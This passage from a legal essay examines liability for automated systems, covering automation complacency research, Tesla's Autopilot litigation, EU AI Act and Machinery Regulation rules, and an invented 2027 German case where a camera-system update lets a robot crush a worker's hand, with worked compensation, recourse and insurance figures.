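A driver's lapse is a weaker excuse for the maker if the system makes such lapses likely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to operate a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. Volunteers did well when checking the engines was their only task.

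Reagan and colleagues (2021) found something similar on the road in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, a study of 20 drivers in Massachusetts. Half of them had a car that could keep itself in its lane. After a month with this feature, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The change suggests that people become less careful as they get used to a system that works, though ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate and inattention does not always lead to a crash.

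The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot. It found that Tesla's warnings did not do enough to keep drivers' attention on the road, and that drivers in the crashes it examined braked or steered late or not at all. However, an investigation of crashes cannot show how attentive Tesla drivers are on ordinary trips, and people also use phones in cars without Autopilot.

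Misunderstanding seems to be a smaller part of the problem. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee did not believe that, but he relied on Autopilot anyway. A clearer explanation might have corrected those 47 drivers' mistake, but it would probably have done less for a driver who knew the rule and had stopped following it.

A hospital that uses a diagnostic system has much the same problem. Suppose a radiologist has to confirm every result, and the system is wrong on one scan in 200. If she reads 50 scans a day, she will come across an error about once every four days. She also has patients to see and reports to write, so the conditions resemble those in which the volunteers did badly. A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but she might become less likely to notice them.

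The system's provider may be able to see this happening in its records. If they show that she now confirms each scan in four seconds, the provider is in a similar position to Tesla after McGee's twentieth strikeout. It could require her to mark the suspicious area before she sees the system's answer, or insert test scans with known errors. If it did neither and relied on an instruction to "review carefully", it would have a weak defence if she approved a wrong result.

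The AI Act's oversight duties would apply to the diagnostic system if it is high-risk, but they do not apply directly to Autopilot, because cars fall under Section B of Annex I. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. Until it writes those rules, an injured bystander would have to rely on existing vehicle safety rules to show that a carmaker had breached a mandatory requirement.

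### When a warning should relieve the maker

Bloom regarded the messages on the car's display as instructions rather than warnings, so they did not satisfy a manufacturer's duty to warn under Florida law. McGee was instructed to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not warned that he could kill someone if he did not. The manual did mention serious injury and death, but McGee had never read it. Not having read it would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom left the question to the jury because the manual was available only in electronic form, and Cummings considered it hard to access.

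There is a good case for letting a clear warning protect the maker from liability. A driver has a licence, can see the road and can put the phone away, while the maker cannot supervise every trip. If companies had to pay whenever someone ignored an instruction, they might remove features that help careful drivers, or restrict them so heavily that nobody used them. Tesla warns that liability would deter new safety technology. Drivers might also take their own duties less seriously if they expected the carmaker to pay.

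The counterargument is that a warning costs the maker almost nothing, so a company could use one to avoid a more expensive but more effective safeguard. Tesla told drivers not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, but its software let them. It also had months of data showing that this driver kept ignoring the alerts, including 23 strikeouts, so it is difficult to call his behaviour unforeseeable.

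A Munich court took a similar view in 2022. Reuters reported that the court ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X, because Autopilot did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked without reason. Tesla argued that the system was not meant for city traffic, but the court said drivers could not reasonably switch it on and off for each type of road, because that would distract them. This is only a first-instance decision about a defective purchase, but its reasoning would be useful to an injured bystander who argued that a restriction in the manual was unrealistic.

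How much a warning protects a provider or maker should depend largely on what it requires people to do. A hospital can follow "Do not use this system to examine children" by checking the patient's age, so a provider that gives this instruction prominently should usually be able to rely on it, at least if it has no sign that hospitals ignore it. "Remain alert at all times" is harder to follow because people are bad at staying alert for long periods, especially when the system seldom fails. A maker should get much less protection from that sort of warning, and less still if it could have added a simple technical safeguard, such as a longer lockout after a strikeout.

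## An injury at an AI-controlled machine in a factory

The accident in this section is invented and takes place in May 2027 at a German company that makes steel cupboards. A robot lifts panels off a conveyor. It has no fence because a camera system is supposed to stop it whenever somebody comes too close. A vision firm developed the camera system, and a robot maker built it into the robot and sells the two as one product. An integrator, a company that assembles production lines for others, combined the robot with a gripper and the conveyor. The line started up in February 2027.

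In May the vision firm writes an update to reduce false stops, and the robot maker approves it and sends it to customers. The old version recognised kneeling people, but the new one often misses them. When a worker kneels to pick up a dropped screw, the robot keeps moving and crushes his hand. The production line stops for five working days.

### The safety rules after the Omnibus

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to the camera system. Under the EU's official text, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply, including the classification rule in Article 6(1). The Act's division of duties between provider and deployer therefore has almost no effect here. For example, Article 26 does not require the factory to appoint competent overseers, although German workplace safety law still requires it to assess the robot's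 risks.

The main safety law is now the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation. The Regulation covers software as well as moving parts, and EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects a machine's safety include a camera system that detects people. The line started up a few weeks after the Regulation began to apply, so the new rules cover it.

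The Commission still has to add the AI requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislature. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, reported in August that the Commission had started work. *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association vbw, noted the same month that the Commission had not yet adopted any. As of early December, no draft appears to have been published. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two, so the Commission should adopt the acts by early April 2028.

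The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The list leaves out Articles 25 and 26. So even after 2028, the vision firm and the robot maker may have no legal duty to agree in writing on technical help, and the factory may have no duties as a deployer.

Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the gap before 2028. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to react to a colleague and leaves no record of why. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has nothing equivalent to the AI Act's rules for AI systems. This criticism is fair for training data, which would matter here if the vision firm had trained the update on too few pictures of kneeling people. But the Regulation has some rules for software that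 performs a safety function. For example, machines must be able to keep a log of new versions of that software for five years after each upload, so an investigator could at least establish which version was running in May.

### Is the camera system a safety component?

The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the classification still matters. One condition for being high-risk is that the system is a safety component or is itself a machine. The camera system is a safety component under either part of the new definition, because its purpose is to protect people and its failure endangers them. A second camera that only checks the panels for scratches would normally fall outside the definition, even if mounted on the same robot.

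According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as the only one that matters for high-risk status. The Machinery Regulation's definition covers only components sold separately, so the same camera could be a safety component under one law but not the other.

The other condition for high-risk status is that product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this for safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations considered the meaning of this phrase unsettled. The camera system learned from pictures before its release and changes only when someone installs an update. If the phrase covers only systems that keep learning during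 use, it does not cover the camera system.

It may need an outside assessment anyway, because the Regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people. Their makers can assess them without an outside body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as proof of compliance. EUROGIP notes that the Regulation has no such standards for AI yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act once those are available. Until then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on the current state of science and technology, partly to limit their liability.

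The associations had asked to delay the Regulation's AI provisions by at least 24 months, and the trade unions opposed the delay. IBF Solutions found in March 2026 that a revised version of the associations' paper had dropped the request.

### Which companies the worker can sue

Under the 2024 Directive, the worker can claim from any manufacturer of the defective product or component.

| Company | Role under the 2024 Directive | Strictly liable for the injury? |
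|---|---|---|
| Vision firm | Manufacturer of a component | Yes, if its update made the robot defective |
| Robot maker | Manufacturer of the robot | Yes, because it approved and supplied the update |
| Integrator | Probably manufacturer of the complete line | Only if the update was within its control |
| Factory | User | No |

The integrator's position is the hardest to determine. Under machinery law, a company that combines several machines so that they work as a whole is the manufacturer of the result. It is probably also the manufacturer under the Directive's definition. If the integrator had only bolted a finished robot to the floor, it would have provided a service, and the worker would have to prove that the integrator was careless.

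As a manufacturer, the integrator can argue that the line was safe in February and became defective in May. This defence fails if the integrator authorised the update. A contract under which the integrator set up the line to receive the robot maker's updates automatically might count as authorisation. If the factory arranged the updates itself, the integrator has a good defence.

The worker should have little trouble proving a defect, because an expert can run the old and new software on the stored camera images and compare the results. If the robot did not meet a requirement of the Machinery Regulation that protects against such injuries, the court must also presume that it was defective. Removing machinery from the AI Act's direct rules therefore weakens his claim less than it may seem.

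### Why he cannot sue his employer

In Germany, the worker almost certainly can't sue the factory that ran the robot. Employers there pay for a statutory accident insurance scheme, which covers his treatment, rehabilitation and much of his lost income. It also pays a pension if the injury lastingly reduces his earning capacity by at least 20%. He does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. In return, section 104 of Book VII of the Social Code frees the employer from liability for the injury unless the employer caused the accident intentionally or it happened on certain journeys. Section 105 gives his colleagues similar protection.

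This is a reasonable exchange for most workers, who get money quickly and do not have to take their employer to court. But the scheme pays nothing for pain and suffering, so a worker who wants compensation for that has to claim against somebody outside the company.

The protection does not cover the robot maker or the vision firm. Under section 116 of Book X, the worker's claim against them passes to the accident insurer to the extent that the insurer pays for the same kind of loss. The factory must continue his wages for up to six weeks, and his claim against the two companies for those wages passes to the factory in the same way. The 2024 Directive allows these transfers.

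Suppose the injury costs €120,000 in total:

- The accident insurer pays €90,000 for treatment, lost income and a pension.
- The factory pays €6,000 in wages while he is off work.
- The worker is left with €24,000, mostly for pain and suffering.

All three claim from the robot maker, which has to pay the full €120,000. It can then seek reimbursement from the vision firm. German law divides the cost mainly according to how far each company caused the harm. Suppose a court assigns 75% to the vision firm for writing the update and 25% to the robot maker for approving it without testing it on kneeling people. The vision firm would owe the robot maker €90,000, and the robot maker would bear the remaining €30,000.

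If the vision firm were a small company and the robot maker had agreed to waive recourse, as the Directive permits for software, the robot maker would bear the whole €120,000. The worker and the insurer would be unaffected, provided that the robot maker could pay.

### The lost week of production

The five-day stop costs the factory €40,000 a day in lost profit and continuing costs, and the factory also owes a customer €50,000 for late deliveries. Its total loss is €250,000, more than twice the cost of the injury. The Directive doesn't cover any of this, and German tort law rarely compensates financial loss caused by carelessness. The factory therefore depends on its contract with the integrator, since it has no contract with the other two suppliers.

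Even that claim is uncertain, because damages for breach of contract in Germany normally require fault, and a seller is not usually liable for its supplier's negligence. If the integrator could not have discovered the flaw in the update, it may owe nothing for the lost production. A well-advised factory would insist on a clause making the integrator responsible for its suppliers' software.

The integrator would probably accept such a clause only with a cap on its liability. Suppose the cap is €100,000. Under its contract with the robot maker, the integrator can recover up to €60,000, and the robot maker can recover up to €20,000 from the vision firm, which is the price of a year's licences. The €20,000 cap does not apply to personal injury, so it does not affect the €90,000 above. The table shows what each company finally bears.

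| Company | Injury | Lost production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision firm | €90,000 | €20,000 | €110,000 |
| Robot maker | €30,000 | €40,000 | €70,000 |
| Integrator | €0 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Factory | €0 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Total | €120,000 | €250,000 | €370,000 |

The vision firm, which wrote the faulty update, bears three quarters of the cost of the injury but only 8% of the cost of the lost production. The factory bears 60% of the cost of the lost production, although it did nothing wrong. Many contracts are harsher and exclude lost profit altogether.

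There is a decent argument for this result. The vision firm sells the same software to small workshops and car plants, and cannot know how much an hour's stoppage costs each customer. The factory knows its own costs and can keep spare stock or buy insurance. If the vision firm had to cover every customer's lost production, it would have to charge the workshop for the car plant's risk. But a low cap gives a company less reason to test for faults that stop production without hurting anyone, such as a camera system that detects people who are not there.

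Courts do not always enforce liability caps. German law does not let a company exclude liability for its own intentional breaches in advance. Courts also review standard terms, even between businesses, and rarely accept a cap that covers gross negligence or that falls below the typical, foreseeable loss from breach of an essential duty. A stopped production line is a fairly typical result of a robot failure. It is therefore dangerous for an integrator to have a weaker cap than its suppliers. Suppose the integrator had promised to test each update but carelessly failed to test this one, and a court struck down its cap. It would owe the factory €250,000 but could recover at most €60,000 from the robot maker, so it would bear at least €190,000.

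An indemnity, unlike a cap, is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually its liability to third parties. If the vision firm had indemnified the robot maker against all injury claims caused by the vision firm's software, it would reimburse the full €120,000 instead of 75%. The law firm Reed Smith advises everyone in the supply chain, including software suppliers, to review indemnities, other contract terms and insurance cover in light of the 2024 Directive.

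### Whether insurance pays

An indemnity from the vision firm is worth little if the firm cannot pay. If the firm went bankrupt before reimbursing anyone, the robot maker would bear €180,000 instead of €70,000, because it could not recover the €120,000 it had paid for the injury or the €60,000 it had paid to the integrator. A robot maker should therefore ask for proof of the vision firm's insurance.

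Insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard terms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would probably not affect the vision firm, because its software recognises people in pictures and does not generate content. For some management and professional liability policies, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that covers practically any use or development of AI. A clause like that in the vision firm's liability policy would make it almost useless, since AI is the firm's whole business.

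Older policies that do not mention AI may cover the injury because they cover bodily injury from products. But Nicolas warns insurance brokers that Germany's new product liability law can leave gaps in existing business policies. Reed Smith recommends checking in particular whether a policy covers lost data and the longer period in which victims can claim.

The factory may have business interruption insurance, but such policies usually pay only when physical damage to insured property causes the interruption. The robot is undamaged and stopped because it had injured someone and nobody trusted its software. Unless the policy covers software faults or closures after an accident, the factory bears the €150,000 itself. Some insurers, including Munich Re since 2018, sell separate cover for AI that performs worse than promised. A factory that relies heavily on one camera system might find this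 cover worth buying.

### If someone had switched off a sensor

Suppose the production line also had a laser scanner that stopped the robot when anyone crossed a marking on the floor. A supervisor switched the scanner off in April because it kept interrupting production. The robot would have stopped in time if the scanner had been on. A court finds the factory 40% at fault.

The worker still cannot sue the factory or the supervisor, because even if they switched off the scanner on purpose, they did not intend to hurt him. However, section 110 of Book VII lets the accident insurer recover its costs from an employer or colleague who caused an accident through gross negligence, and disabling a safety device is a good example of gross negligence.

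The amount the robot maker owes is harder to determine. Normally it would pay the worker in full and recover 40% from the factory, but here it cannot recover that share because the factory is not liable to the worker. German courts have dealt with this by reducing the worker's claim against the third party by the employer's share.

| Claimant | Full claim on the robot maker | Claim reduced by 40% |
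|---|---|---|
| Worker | €24,000 | €14,400 |
| Accident insurer | €90,000 | €54,000 |
| Factory (wages) | €6,000 | €3,600 |
| Total | €120,000 | €72,000 |

The reduction is fair to the robot maker but costs the worker €9,600 because of something his supervisor did. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 13 of the 2024 Directive, under which a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The robot maker could reply that the Directive leaves recourse to national law and that the reduction only replaces the recourse the company has lost. The worker seems to have the better argument, because the Directive protects victims first and leaves the companies to divide the loss between themselves. The insurer needs the protection less, since it may be able to recover the missing €36,000 from the factory.

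The robot maker could also deny that its robot was defective, on the grounds that the line was safe when both safeguards were working. That argument would be more convincing if the scanner had been difficult to disable. If the scanner's false stops had made it a nuisance and the robot's records showed that the scanner had been off for weeks, the robot maker would have much the same problem as Tesla had with the warnings McGee ignored.

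The factory would normally still receive €100,000 on its contract claim, because its share of the fault reduces the claim from €250,000 to €150,000, which is above the integrator's €100,000 cap. But it could receive nothing if the contract ended the integrator's responsibility once anyone disabled a safety device.

### If the factory had retrained the system

In another version, there is no update, but the factory itself retrains the camera system in April on 3,000 of its own pictures because the system keeps mistaking hanging jackets for people. None of the pictures shows anyone kneeling, and the retrained system no longer recognises kneeling people.

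If the vision firm supplied the retraining tool, it expected customers to make such changes. A tool that lets a factory remove an essential safety function without a test or warning may well be defective. The worker could then still claim from the vision firm, and from the robot maker if it had built the tool into its product. As with the switched-off scanner, there would be a dispute over a reduction for the factory's share of the fault.

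The result changes much more if the vision firm had locked the model and the factory bypassed the lock. The makers could then argue that their system was safe when they supplied it and that the dangerous change was outside their control. The factory might even become a manufacturer under the 2024 Directive if the retraining was a substantial modification.

For that test, the Directive refers to product safety law, here the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation covers digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan, but only if they create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires certain further protective measures, such as a new guard that involves changing the safety controls. The retrained robot is plainly more dangerous, but the factory could argue that the robot needs no new guard because reinstalling the original model would solve the problem.

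The worker would gain little from winning that argument, since section 104 also protects the factory against other statutory claims for his injury. He could argue that the Directive overrides this protection, because it makes manufacturers liable and contains no express exception for employers. If this second argument failed, and the original system was not defective, he would keep his insurance benefits and wages but get none of the remaining €24,000.

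The factory would bear its whole €250,000 loss and the €6,000 in wages. If a court considered breaking the lock grossly negligent, the insurer could also recover its €90,000 from the factory, bringing the factory's total cost to €346,000.
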